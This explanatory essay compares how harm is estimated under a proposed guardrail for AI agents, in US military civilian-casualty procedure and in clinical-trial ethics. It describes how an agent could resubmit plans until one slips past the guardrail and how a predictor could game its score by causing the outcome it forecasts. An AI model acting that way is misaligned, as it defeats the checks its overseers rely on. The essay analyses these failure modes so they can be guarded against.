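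Bengio and colleagues leave the definition of H to people, since it is a judgment about values. They concede that a definition able to withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They reply that H need not be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. A poor definition would not give the predictor a bad goal, the way a poor reward might give an agent one. The designer can also write H in ordinary language, and the predictor can spread its probability over several readings. If it is unclear whether "the customer loses data" includes data that somebody could rebuild, the estimate would reflect both possibilities.

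This protects the predictor better than it protects the customer, because an agent that keeps proposing plans until one passes may find a harm that H doesn't cover or a case that the predictor misjudges. Bengio and colleagues listed such loopholes as an open problem in 2024. A yes-or-no event also omits severity, so a $500 loss and a $50,000 loss count the same. A designer could account for severity by asking about several events, such as losses above $1,000 and losses above $10,000.

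Whoever assembles the data also influences the estimates. A storage company could leave most of its customers' losses out of the records, and a predictor trained honestly on those records would produce low estimates. The 2026 argument assumes that nobody has chosen the data or the prior to steer the results. The builder still has a stake even when the predictor has none, so an outside party would have reason to inspect the data.

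### When doing nothing is also dangerous

The guardrail rule treats withholding as the safe choice. Suppose instead that the disk is nearly full and a customer's service has a 30% chance of crashing tonight unless the agent frees some space. Deleting the snapshot would prevent the crash but has a 2% chance of losing needed data.

If H covers only lost data, deletion might raise its probability from 0.01% to 2%. That raises the log-odds by about 5.3, so a guardrail with a threshold of 2 would block the deletion and allow the crash. If H covers both kinds of harm, deletion lowers the probability from 30% to 2%, and the guardrail allows it. But the guardrail would also allow an action that lowered the probability only from 30% to 29%, because it compares the action only with doing nothing, not with better alternatives.

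Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that situations where withholding is risky need separate analysis, and that agents need a conservative fallback. Here the fallback might be to wake an employee or move the snapshot to another disk. The predictor can estimate each option's risk, but the operator has to supply the options.

### Predictions that change events

A forecast can affect what it predicts, which researchers call performative prediction. Suppose a supplier has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast is low, but a 99% chance if the forecast is high, because a high forecast would make its customers leave. Either 5% or 99% would be an accurate forecast once published.

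If developers scored the predictor after the event with the squared penalty described earlier, its average penalty would be 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475, for the low forecast and 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099, for the high one. It could therefore get a better score by predicting the failure and thereby causing it. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that a system maximising its long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable. One of their remedies is to ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the system does not exist or has no influence. This removes the incentive, but the answer may be wrong for the real world, where people read the forecast.

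The 2026 proposal treats publishing a forecast as an action and examines what would happen after each possible forecast is published. A forecast is consistent if the predictor would still give it after accounting for the effect of publishing it. When several forecasts are consistent, software outside the predictor chooses among them by explicit, auditable rules, such as choosing the one with the least predicted harm. For the supplier, the software would publish 5%.

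Sometimes no forecast stays accurate once someone acts on it. Suppose an employee investigates whenever the forecast risk of losing the snapshot is above 1%, and investigating always prevents the loss. A forecast of 2% then makes the true risk zero, while a forecast of zero leaves it at 2%. The proposal is to release the forecast that comes closest to staying accurate. For a guardrail, it may be better to forecast how likely a loss would be if the agent deleted the snapshot without any further check. That probability is 2% whatever the employee does after reading the forecast.

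A prediction can change events without giving the predictor a stake in them, provided that training ignores those changes. Whoever writes the outside rules then chooses between self-fulfilling forecasts. Bengio and colleagues also try to define disinterest mathematically. They require that swapping futures the prior treats as equally likely make no difference to training. Their example shows that this condition rules out only some kinds of steering. A number moves left or right at random, and published forecasts influence the direction. A predictor that satisfies the condition cannot steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because −5 is an equally likely mirror image, but it could steer the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image.

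### What exists so far

Nobody has yet reported a finished predictor of this kind. Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal organisation, in June 2025 to develop one, with $40 million from philanthropic backers. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the work as still under way. The 2026 paper contains no experiments. It lists requirements for the step that separates facts from claims but gives no finished algorithm. The design also rules out starting from an existing language model, which may already have learned human goals, so a developer would have to train the predictor from scratch. The paper does suggest adapting an existing model as an experiment, to see whether the method makes it safer or more accurate.

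Ordinary language models already have some of the necessary skills. *From Prompts to Posteriors* reports that modern reasoning models (2026) calculate posteriors exactly when the problem determines them, while models that answer without reasoning break the rules of probability. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether seven current models give consistent probabilities. He asked each model for a probability directly, then asked separately for the probabilities needed to calculate it. For example, a model might give a 2% chance that the snapshot is in use. Asked separately, it might give a 10% chance that the finance team restores old snapshots, a 30% chance that this one is in use if the team does, and a 0.1% chance if it doesn't. Those three answers imply 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 0.1%, or about 3.1%, so at least one of the four estimates is wrong.

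The two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, differed from their own calculations by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Haiku 5.5 were substantially inconsistent, even when Potash reworded the questions. In all seven models, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors, so an operator could use this check to find unreliable estimates without waiting for accidents. However, the test used only events with true probabilities between 10% and 90%. An error of 1.5 points hardly matters in that range, but it is almost four times the snapshot's break-even probability. A model can also be consistent and wrong. If it has no information about the yearly restore, both methods may give the same low figure.

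## How armed forces estimate civilian harm before an attack

Armed forces have never had a disinterested predictor to consult, so before an air strike, people inside the chain of command have to estimate how many civilians it may kill or injure, sometimes within minutes. The United States divides this estimate among different people, some of whom never see the target.

### The legal test

Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is military, to choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low, and to drop the attack if the expected harm would be excessive. The United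 States has not joined the protocol, but writers with military experience explain in Just Security, a law and policy forum, that its main targeting rules are also customary law.

Lawyers call this rule proportionality. It compares the civilian harm that the attacker expected, or should have expected, with the advantage that the attacker could reasonably hope for, so the outcome does not settle whether an attack was lawful. If a commander checks carefully and expects one civilian death, but twenty people die because of something nobody could have known, the attack may still have been lawful. A commander who attacks a building expecting twenty civilian deaths for a trivial gain breaks the rule even if the building turns out to be empty. Without the words "should have", a commander could keep the expected harm low by not checking for civilians.

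The snapshot's benefit and loss were both in dollars, but the treaty gives no exchange rate between civilian lives and a destroyed command post. An article in Just Security calls the comparison highly subjective. It argues that the duty to take precautions protects civilians more in practice, because it affects concrete choices such as whether to send a second drone to look for passers-by. That duty also has limits, since the drone may be needed more urgently elsewhere.

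### How the US procedure divides the work

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) is a US military instruction that the government has since released. By early 2021 commands were using a later, classified version, so some details may have changed. The 2015 version assigns the work as follows.

| Task | Who does it | When |
|---|---|---|
| List places that forces may not attack | Regional commands, with intelligence agencies | In advance, with updates |
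| Calculate how far the effects of each weapon reach | A joint technical group | In advance |
| Estimate how many people different kinds of building hold | Intelligence agencies and a national laboratory, under Joint Staff oversight | In advance |
| Set the casualty cut-off value | The President or Secretary of Defense, or a regional commander if they have set none | For each operation |
| Identify the target | Intelligence and operations staff | For each attack |
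| Estimate the civilian harm | Trained and certified analysts | For each attack |
| Weigh the harm against the advantage | The commander | For each attack |
| Approve attacks above the cut-off | The Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they have delegated this | For each attack |

The technical group calculates its figures without knowing the target, so it has no reason to adjust them to suit a particular strike. Specialist agencies take over when ordinary analysts lack the expertise, for example when an attack could release toxic chemicals or cause a flood.

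Before an attack, staff have to answer five questions:

1. Has somebody positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected buildings or environmental hazards within range?
3. Could a different weapon or method reduce the harm and still achieve the aim?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties is the attack likely to cause?
5. Would the harm be excessive compared with the expected advantage, and does the decision have to go to a higher command?

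The harm analyst is not responsible for the first answer and only confirms that somebody else has supplied it.

The analysis has up to five levels. The analyst first draws a wide area around the target and looks for anything civilian inside it. If there is nothing, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise the analyst moves to the next level, which uses more specific information and usually allows a smaller area, but restricts how the attack can be carried out. These restrictions can make the attack more likely to fail or put the attacker's own forces at greater risk. The analyst estimates the number of casualties only at the fifth level. Targets with both military and civilian uses always go to that level, and the analyst counts everyone inside them as a civilian.

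A "low" estimate still allows some risk. At the first three levels, the edge of the area is the distance beyond which an unprotected person standing in the open has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. If twenty people stood just outside it and each had a 5% chance, one serious injury would be expected, but the estimate would still be "low". The 10% limit is a judgment about acceptable risk, so the technical tables contain more than test data. An operator who used an outside party's risk table for an agent could adopt such judgments without noticing.

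The casualty cut-off value (NCV in US documents) is the number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike must go to a higher authority. It differs between operations. McNeal's *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation*, an older study based on public documents and interviews, cites official statements about the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, where the President or the Secretary of Defense had to approve any pre-planned strike that staff expected to cause even one civilian casualty. In an illustrative example in Just Security, a strike expected to cause two civilian casualties requires approval only from a one-star general.

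The cut-off only determines who weighs the expected harm against the benefit. It takes no account of the benefit itself, so it is not the legal limit. An attack that would probably kill one civilian can be disproportionate if it gains almost nothing, and an attack above the cut-off can be lawful. An operator could give an agent a similar rule, such as a cut-off of $500 in expected loss. The agent could then decide for itself if it put the snapshot's expected loss at $50, but would have to leave the decision to the operator if it put the loss at $1,000.

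### Three casualties or one

At the fifth level, the analyst uses a short formula for each place that the attack would affect:

casualty estimate = (affected area in square feet / 1,000) × (people per 1,000 square feet) × (casualty factor).

The density comes from a table for the region and type of building, with separate values for day, night and special events. If there is better current information about the place, the analyst uses that instead. The casualty factor is either 1.0 or 0.25, depending mainly on how exposed the people are. The analyst adds up the results and rounds the total up to a whole number.

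Suppose a building has 1,500 square feet of floor space and a quarter of it is within range, so the affected area is 375 square feet. Take an invented density of 8. A casualty factor of 1.0 gives

0.375 × 8 × 1.0 = 3,

while a factor of 0.25 gives 0.75, which rounds up to 1. With a cut-off of 2, the first estimate sends the decision to a higher authority and the second leaves it with the local commander. One input therefore changes who must decide.

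Small differences in density can do the same. With a factor of 1.0, a density of 5 gives 1.875, which rounds up to 2, but a density of 6 gives 2.25, which rounds up to 3. If the density falls from 8 to 2 at night, the estimate falls from 3 to 1, and the local commander may approve the attack on condition that it happens then.

The analyst also has some discretion. If the buildings near a target differ in strength, the analyst can base the whole calculation on the weakest one, which tends to give a higher estimate, or assess each building separately, which takes longer. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require analysts to apply their chosen technique consistently and tell the commander what they assumed. A commander who would rather not ask for approval has an interest in a lower estimate, and the analyst may work in the same headquarters. Fixed tables and certification limit how far anyone can skew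 the estimate, but someone still has to judge how many people will be in the building at the time of the attack.

The instruction warns commanders not to treat the result as a precise casualty count. Analysts must also tell the commander about the additional risk if they have no images less than 90 days old. But an estimate of 3 could describe a building that always holds three people, or one that is empty nine nights in ten and holds thirty people on the tenth. Both buildings fall on the same side of the cut-off, although a commander might accept the first risk and refuse the second.

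### Estimates made at the scene

When there is no time for the full procedure, someone at the scene can make a "field" estimate, usually aloud. That person may be a forward observer, an aircrew member or a controller who directs aircraft from the ground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a "degraded mode" that can increase risk. They say staff should record the estimate for later review, and commanders should make sure someone in the approval chain is a certified analyst.

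The person at the scene may have the best view of the street but may also be under fire, or be trying to help soldiers who are. The Just Security article acknowledges that civilians are in the greatest danger when there is little time to deliberate. The military still involves the person at the scene, who may know things that nobody else does, but that person works with concepts and tables that others prepared in calmer conditions. An AI agent in the middle of a task could likewise rely on outsiders' tables of severity and accident rates.

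The 2015 instruction exempts some direct-fire weapons from the estimate and does not limit a commander's right of self-defence. It also says that the method should not be the only reason for holding fire on a lawful target. The Just Security article adds that many of these practices come from campaigns against insurgents and would be unworkable in a war against an equally strong opponent. The law would still apply, but forces would have to make many more decisions with worse information.

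### What the number leaves out

The formula assumes the attack goes as planned. It does not account for weapons that malfunction, or for explosions that the attack sets off in stored fuel or ammunition. It also leaves out people whose presence nobody can predict, such as pedestrians and passing drivers. Above all, it assumes the attacker has identified the target correctly. According to a footnote in the instruction, most incidents result from misidentified targets.

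According to McNeal, failed identification accounted for 70% of collateral damage cases and weapon malfunctions for 22%. In the other 8%, somebody had knowingly accepted the harm for the sake of the military advantage. If these figures are right, 92% of cases came from causes that the casualty formula does not cover. The figures include only harm that somebody discovered and explained, so the true shares could differ.

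An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the formula predicts one casualty if the target is a command post, but there is a 10% chance that the building is really a home, where the attack would injure or kill twenty people. The expected number of casualties is then

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9.

The formula still gives 1, and with a cut-off of 2 the decision stays with the local commander. An agent makes the same kind of error when it mistakes a colleague's job for the user's. In both cases, the calculation of the consequences can be sound but about the wrong thing.

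The method is cautious in other ways. Its density tables use the maximum value for each type of activity, and analysts round up, for example from 0.75 to 1. These precautions do little to offset the harm of misidentifying a target, so an estimate may be too high in routine cases and far too low in the rare cases where this happens.

The US military tries to prevent such mistakes. Rules for a particular operation may require two kinds of evidence, such as an intercepted phone call and earlier intelligence about a meeting. If a drone loses sight of the person it is following, staff have to identify that person again before an attack. But the usual standard is "reasonable certainty", which is not defined as a numerical probability. Since the casualty formula doesn't include the remaining doubt, a commander has to weigh it separately.

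### The missing calibration

The figures in the technical tables come from weapons tests, combat observations and computer models. Deriving them this way does not test whether the final estimates match the number of people hurt, a check that a Joint Staff study recommended in 2010. In March 2018 Larry Lewis, who co-wrote the study, and a colleague wrote in Just Security's *Civilian Casualties* that the formal process had "never been calibrated with real world data".

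They did not claim to know in every case whether an estimate was too high or too low. Estimates that are too low put civilians in danger, while estimates that are too high stop attacks that would have harmed nobody. They did think the military systematically struggled to anticipate casualties, because outside reports of deaths often surprised it.

The problem remained nearly three years later. In early 2021, Lewis told Defense Daily that calibrating the military's estimation software with real cases would help. He thought nobody had done it because the work had no sponsor or dedicated funding. The Pentagon had not released any information on whether the software reduced civilian casualties.

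On 17 March 2017, US forces attacked two snipers in a building in West Mosul and killed 105 civilians. According to the Pentagon's investigation, the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. Staff made no informal estimate just before the strike, because the snipers were an immediate threat to Iraqi troops within 65 metres and earlier observation had suggested that few civilians were present. The general who approved the strike did not know that more than a hundred people were inside, which a check might have revealed. The investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known.

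The formula excludes secondary explosions, so it could not have accounted for the explosives. But it could have included the people in the building if somebody had known about them. John Emery, who has written on the ethics of such estimates, told Defense Daily that the military had negligently assumed away a foreseeable danger. The documents conflict on whether staff had information beforehand that the risk to civilians was high. The answer matters because the legal test covers what the attacker should have known as well as what they knew.

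McNeal reports that fewer than 1% of pre-planned operations that followed the procedure caused collateral damage, but that figure depends on how much harm the military notices. Lewis and his co-author point out that video may show several deaths while dozens more people lie under the rubble. If the military detects only one in four harmful strikes, a recorded rate of 1% means a true rate of 4%.

*Legal Implications of the Defect in Pentagon's Civilian Casualty Assessments*, a Just Security piece that shares an author with the 2018 article, argues that undercounting can also distort later estimates. The military uses its record of past strikes to plan new ones, so if it misses deaths from one strike, it will probably expect too few from the next. Checking estimates against the same incomplete records could make poor ones look accurate.

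Official casualty counts can take years to change. The Defense Department's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* for 2025 adds a teenage boy to the two deaths the military had previously acknowledged from an April 2018 strike in Somalia. It also adds eight deaths and fourteen injuries from a January 2018 operation in Iraq.

For 2025, the Department of War counts 153 civilians killed and 243 injured in three strikes in Yemen. Its investigators did not visit the sites or interview witnesses, because other forces contested the area. For one of the strikes, the report's table lists 68 killed and 47 injured, but its text reverses the two figures. Fifteen more incidents were still under assessment in February 2026. The accounts of the strikes omit how many casualties commanders expected, so an outside reader cannot compare the estimates with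 the results.

### How many is too many?

Even with perfectly calibrated estimates, a commander would still have to judge how much harm is excessive. Daniel Statman, Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan and their co-authors tested whether experts agree on that judgment, in an experiment described in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*. They recruited 289 scholars of law and the ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. Each participant read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much civilian harm would be legitimate.

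The experts did not agree. The level of agreement also differed considerably between Americans and non-Americans, among both scholars and officers. Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian casualties than American officers. Sulitzeanu-Kenan says the researchers had hoped the experts would help them find a coefficient for converting military value into a permitted number of casualties, but the experts could not provide one.

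Survey answers may differ from decisions in war, so the comparison between the two groups of officers doesn't show which army causes more civilian casualties. But ignorance probably doesn't explain the lack of agreement, because the participants included people who study the rule professionally and people who might have to apply it.

The study also shows that a better estimate would sometimes help little. Suppose one officer would accept at most two civilian casualties for a certain target and another would accept ten. Refining the estimate from "about five" to "exactly six" would not resolve their disagreement. They would agree only if the number were below three or above ten. Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the institute, concludes that proportionality should focus on the steps an army takes before an attack and on how it investigates afterwards. A reviewer can check whether those steps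 happened without first agreeing on how many civilian casualties a target justifies.

Officers may still disagree, but the cut-off value makes a more senior person responsible for the judgment once the estimated civilian harm exceeds a set number. Two local commanders with very different views must then send the same strike to the same authority.

### Changes since 2025

US doctrine no longer uses the term "casualty cut-off value", according to Just Security, but the authority to approve a strike still depends on how many civilian casualties are allowed under the operation's rules. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), which cites interviews with current and former national security staff, reports that the Trump administration has also lowered the level of authorisation for lethal force. More of the weighing of military benefit against civilian harm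 therefore happens lower in the chain of command, closer to the people who want the strike.

In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to address several weaknesses in its estimates. It called for a common database of civilian harm, a centre of expertise, and more use of red teams, independent groups that challenge a plan in order to catch errors such as misidentified targets. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, found that seven of the plan's eleven objectives were mostly complete by February 2025 and the other four were partly complete. Work then stalled or went backwards, and by the end of September 2025 the department had fully met none of them. The Army stopped funding red-team instructors and the database, which was due to begin operating on 1 October 2025.

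The plan also required standard terms for levels of certainty. The DoD Inspector General concluded that the Joint Staff's work on this did not meet the plan's intent, but the Joint Staff disputed that conclusion. A separate advisory from February 2026 remains classified, but its title recommends that the department standardise its targeting terminology. Vague terms can matter as much as a wrong population density. Suppose an intelligence officer writes that a building is "probably" a command post and means 70%, but the commander takes it to mean 95%. If the building would otherwise be a home for twenty people, the commander counts one expected casualty from a mistake (5% of twenty), while the officer would count six (30% of twenty).

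The department also cut the staff who worked on civilian harm from just under 200 people to about two dozen, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, went from 16 such staff to one after saying it needed at least nine.

Senior commanders had opposed this. In early 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth offered them three options: cutting 65% of the staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, or ending the programme. Nine chose the first, and two asked to keep the whole programme. Central Command warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. The Army's civilian leadership called the programme redundant. Commanders have an interest in getting strikes approved, but they also lose weapons, allies and public support when a strike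 hits the wrong building. Those losses gave them a reason to keep staff whose job was sometimes to argue against a strike.

On the first day of the war with Iran in February 2026, a US strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed more than 100 children. According to early reports on the military's investigation, the cause was outdated intelligence. If those reports are right, the error came before any calculation of casualties. Senators have asked whether the staff cuts contributed, but no published evidence shows whether they did.

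The programme may partly return. In April 2026 a senior Pentagon official proposed giving it a staff of 70, and Defense One reported in August that the commanders supported the idea. In September, however, the United States sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters on protecting civilians, an effort it had co-founded, according to *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026).

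### Software and the judgment of proportionality

Software already helps with the estimates. Central Command told Defense Daily that its analysts may use a program called DCiDE, but that the program requires their direct input and the estimation method is not an algorithm. Lewis and his co-author suggested in 2018 that machine learning could also find patterns in past cases and anticipate where civilians would be. They mentioned Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to analyse intelligence with AI, as one programme that could do this.

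A model of that kind would need reliable records of past harm, both to learn from and to show that it works. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) describes an unreleased report on the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The centre went from 40 staff to nine during 2025 and scrapped a database of civilian harm, while developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the Minab strike. The Pentagon normally uses "civilian harm assessment" to mean a review of a past operation. If the assistant does these reviews and misses deaths, its errors could affect both the official count and later estimates.

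It is harder to say whether a machine may judge proportionality. Articles 51 and 57 of Additional Protocol I do not mention machines, and Article 57 places its duties on those who plan or decide on an attack. This can be read as requiring a person to make the judgment. One can also argue that a commander may rely on a machine's judgment if that is reasonable, much as commanders rely on technical tables they cannot check themselves. Under the second reading, calibration matters legally, because it is hard to show that relying on an estimator is reasonable if nobody has compared its estimates with the harm that occurred.

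Good calibration would cover only half of the test. To decide what is excessive, the machine would also need a standard for how much civilian harm a given military advantage justifies, and Statman and his co-authors found that experts don't agree on one. A machine trained on the American officers' answers would probably permit more civilian casualties than one trained on the Israeli officers' answers. Either machine would be more consistent than a group of officers, but that would not show that its standard was right or that anyone with authority had chosen it.

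Some rules limit civilian harm without weighing it against military advantage. In 2013 the Obama administration required "near certainty" that counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities would not kill or injure civilians. If someone defined near certainty as a specific probability, software could block strikes that didn't meet it, or refer any strike with estimated civilian harm above a cut-off to a more senior officer. A person would still have to approve every strike that went ahead, and the software would still depend on someone having identified the right building.

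## How medicine divides the judgment of risk and benefit

Commanders rarely learn how far their estimates were from the harm that followed, whereas clinical trials are designed to measure the effects of a treatment. Researchers assign participants to treatments at random and count what happens in each group. Nobody can observe how the same patient would have fared on the other treatment, but comparing two large groups that, apart from treatment, differ only by chance shows the average difference. Medicine also splits the judgment of risk and benefit among several parties and deliberately withholds certain information from some of them.

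### One trial from proposal to approval

Suppose a company wants to test a new pill for preventing migraines on 1,000 adults who have them often. For three months, half would take the pill and half a placebo. Participants could take painkillers, but not an older drug that already prevents some migraines. Each participant would also have a lumbar puncture, in which a doctor draws spinal fluid through a needle in the lower back, so that researchers can study how the pill works.

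| Party | Estimates | Decides | Kept away from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Likely risks and benefits, from laboratory work and earlier trials | What to propose | Who takes the pill, and results by group |
| Ethics board | Whether the investigator's account is plausible and complete | Whether the trial may start and continue | The vote, for any member with a conflicting interest |
| Participant | What the risks would mean in their own life | Whether to join, and when to leave | Which treatment they are taking |
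| Data monitoring committee | Benefit and harm so far in each group | Whether to recommend stopping | Running the trial, and normally any financial stake in the pill |
| Regulator | Benefit and harm in all the evidence | Whether the company may sell the pill, and with what warnings | Shares in drug companies |

The investigator knows the pill best but has the most to gain from going ahead. In the United States, the ethics board is called an institutional review board and has at least five members, including one non-scientist and one person with no other tie to the institution. A federal rule, 45 CFR 46.111, defines its task. Penn IRB's *Criteria for IRB Approval of Research* (2023) sets out this rule and the matching rule of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator.

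The rule first requires researchers to minimise risk, where possible by using procedures that participants are having anyway. If some participants need a lumbar puncture for their own diagnosis, the researchers should use fluid from that procedure instead of doing a second puncture. UC Davis IRB's *Risks and Benefits of Research* explains that the board cannot approve the trial unless the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits for participants and the importance of the knowledge gained. The rule gives no formula for "reasonable".

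The version of the rule in the Social Security Administration's *Criteria for IRB approval of research* does settle the baseline, however, because it limits boards to the risks and benefits that result from the research. A board should therefore ignore the side effects of treatment that participants would have received anyway. An investigator cannot make an experimental pill look safer by comparing it with an unusually dangerous alternative that nobody would have taken.

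Participants then weigh the risks and benefits for themselves. Two people can accept the same estimate of a lumbar puncture's risk and still choose differently because one dreads needles. Participants rely on a consent form that the investigator wrote and the board checked, but they have time to read it and ask questions, which puts them in a better position than a user who gets a permission prompt every few minutes.

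Before the trial starts, the FDA has 30 days to review the plan and can block it. When the company later applies to sell the pill, FDA staff receive data on individual participants and can redo the company's analysis. They may also consult a panel of outside experts, whose vote does not bind the agency. Even after approval, a doctor has to judge whether the pill suits a particular patient.

### Two methods for weighing the risks

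Ethicists have proposed two main methods for making the board's judgment more systematic. Charles Weijer and Paul Miller developed component analysis, which *The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees* describes step by step. The board assesses each procedure in the trial separately, so that the likely benefits of one cannot justify the risks of another. It first asks whether there is reason to believe a procedure could directly benefit the participant.

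If a procedure is meant to benefit the participant, it must meet the standard of clinical equipoise, meaning that expert practitioners honestly disagree about which treatment is better. It must also be consistent with competent care, and its risks must be reasonable given the possible benefits to the participant. If a procedure serves only the research, the board asks whether the researchers have minimised its risks and whether the knowledge justifies them. For vulnerable participants such as children, there is also a limit on how risky such a procedure may be.

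In the migraine trial, the lumbar puncture serves only the research. The board must weigh its risks against what researchers would learn from the spinal fluid, and cannot justify it on the grounds that the pill might help. The placebo is a bigger problem because experts agree that the older drug works better than nothing, so there is no equipoise between the placebo and the best available care. Under component analysis, the board should reject this design.

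David Wendler and Franklin Miller proposed the net risks test instead. Whatever a procedure is for, the board compares its risks and benefits for the participant with those of the alternatives outside the trial. If the procedure is worse for the participant, the difference is its net risk. The board then asks whether the net risks, separately and together, are low enough and whether the value of the knowledge justifies them.

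Suppose the older drug prevents two days of migraine a month. Ignoring its side effects, somebody on the placebo gives up six migraine-free days over the trial. If one lumbar puncture in ten causes a headache that lasts four days, it adds an average of 0.4 headache days. Suppose also that the new pill looks about as good as the older drug, so that taking it carries no net risk. A participant has an even chance of getting the placebo, so joining the trial costs

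0.5 × 6 + 0.4 = 3.4 headache days

on average, or 3,400 for all 1,000 participants. A board could decide that this is a tolerable price for finding out whether the pill works, as long as participants understand what they are giving up. The two methods can therefore give opposite verdicts on the same estimates.

Supporters of component analysis object that the net risks test lets doctors knowingly give patients inferior treatment. Wendler and Franklin Miller reply that equipoise does not limit the size of the risk, since experts can disagree about which of two dangerous treatments is better, and that many procedures serve both care and research. Enrolling only people whom the older drug had failed to help would satisfy both sides in this trial, because the placebo would no longer deprive participants of anything that works.

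The methods also differ in what an estimator must do. A board can often establish that experts disagree without quantifying anything, but it needs magnitudes to apply the net risks test. *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks* notes that a doctor in ordinary practice should avoid any treatment with a net risk, whereas a research board may accept a small one and so has to estimate its size. How boards should do that remained an open research question.

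An operator could apply the central rule of component analysis to an agent. Suppose the agent copies the old snapshot to an open folder to inspect it before deletion. The $200 saved by the deletion does not justify exposing the data, because the agent could have inspected the snapshot in place.

### When to stop a trial

During the trial, the people who treat and assess participants do not know who is taking the pill. If they did, they might record a vague stomach complaint as a side effect in one group and overlook it in the other. A data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians from outside the trial, therefore watches for harm while the trial is running. A separate statistician sends the committee the results for each group. The committee can recommend continuing, changing or stopping the trial, but the company usually makes the formal decision.

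The committee agrees on a stopping rule before it sees any results. Suppose it plans five looks at the data, one each time another 200 participants finish. At each look, the statistician calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the pill had no effect. With a limit of 5% and a single look, a useless pill has a 5% chance of appearing to make a difference. If the committee applied the same limit at every look, that chance would rise to about 14% over five looks and 19% over ten, because each look adds another chance of a false result. The figure for five looks is lower than the 23% chance of at least one false result in five separate trials, because each look includes the data from the earlier ones.

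A common rule, named after the statisticians John Haybittle and Richard Peto, stops a trial early only if the p-value is below 0.1% and keeps the 5% limit for the final analysis. Four early looks then add at most 4 × 0.1%, so the total chance of a false positive is at most 5.4%. An agent that resubmits plans until a checker approves one also gets repeated chances to pass by luck, so an operator could make the limit stricter with each attempt.

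Now suppose that by the third look 12 participants have had serious liver damage, ten on the pill and two on the placebo. If the pill made no difference, each case would be equally likely to occur in either group, and a split at least this uneven would happen 3.9% of the time. With a limit of 0.1%, the trial would continue. Even with 15 cases, it would stop only if the split were at least 14 to 1.

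Many trials therefore accept weaker evidence for harm than for benefit. Stopping early on a lucky result could bring a useless drug to market, but any delay in recognising harm leaves participants exposed to it. With a limit of 1% for harm, a split of 11 to 1 would be enough. Committees also treat such limits as guidance, and may recommend stopping sooner if the pattern of harm is convincing for other reasons. Trials that stop early because of an apparent benefit tend to exaggerate it, for the same reason that the plan that looks best out of ten tends to do worse than expected.

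The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s shows that a monitoring committee can detect harm that individual doctors cannot. Doctors were already giving drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to people who had survived heart attacks, believing that a steadier rhythm would prevent deaths. In 1989 the trial stopped testing two of the drugs. By the final count, 63 of the 755 participants taking them had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. A doctor who lost a patient on one of these drugs could not know whether the drug was responsible, because these patients were at high risk anyway. Detecting the harm required comparing the number of deaths in each group.

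### How accurate are the estimators?

*Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (Benjamin, Hey and colleagues, 2022) tested investigators' predictions about their own trials. The researchers invited the leaders of 4,443 newly registered trials to estimate the probabilities of several events, and 740 replied. Once results were in, they scored each forecast with the squared penalty described earlier, called the Brier score. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets an average penalty of 0.25.

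| Event | Trials with a known result | Average forecast | Actual frequency | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistically significant result in favour of the treatment | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 |
| Trial recruits as many people as planned | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 |
| Trial closes on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 |

On the main scientific result, investigators did no better than somebody who always said 50%, and they did much worse on the other two events. Always giving the historical rate of 27.3% for closing on time would have cut the penalty from 0.52 to 0.14. The forecasts did help rank trials by their chance of success on the main result. Between a trial that succeeded and one that did not, the investigator of the successful trial had given the higher probability about 76% of the time. As with overconfident AI agents, somebody with records of past forecasts could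 use this ranking to produce better probabilities. Only one investigator in six replied, so those who did may not be typical.

Benjamin and colleagues also asked investigators whether more than 10% of participants on a single treatment, or 15% on a combination, would have severe side effects. They did not report those results because trials record side effects too inconsistently for anyone to score the forecasts, which are the ones that matter most to an ethics board.

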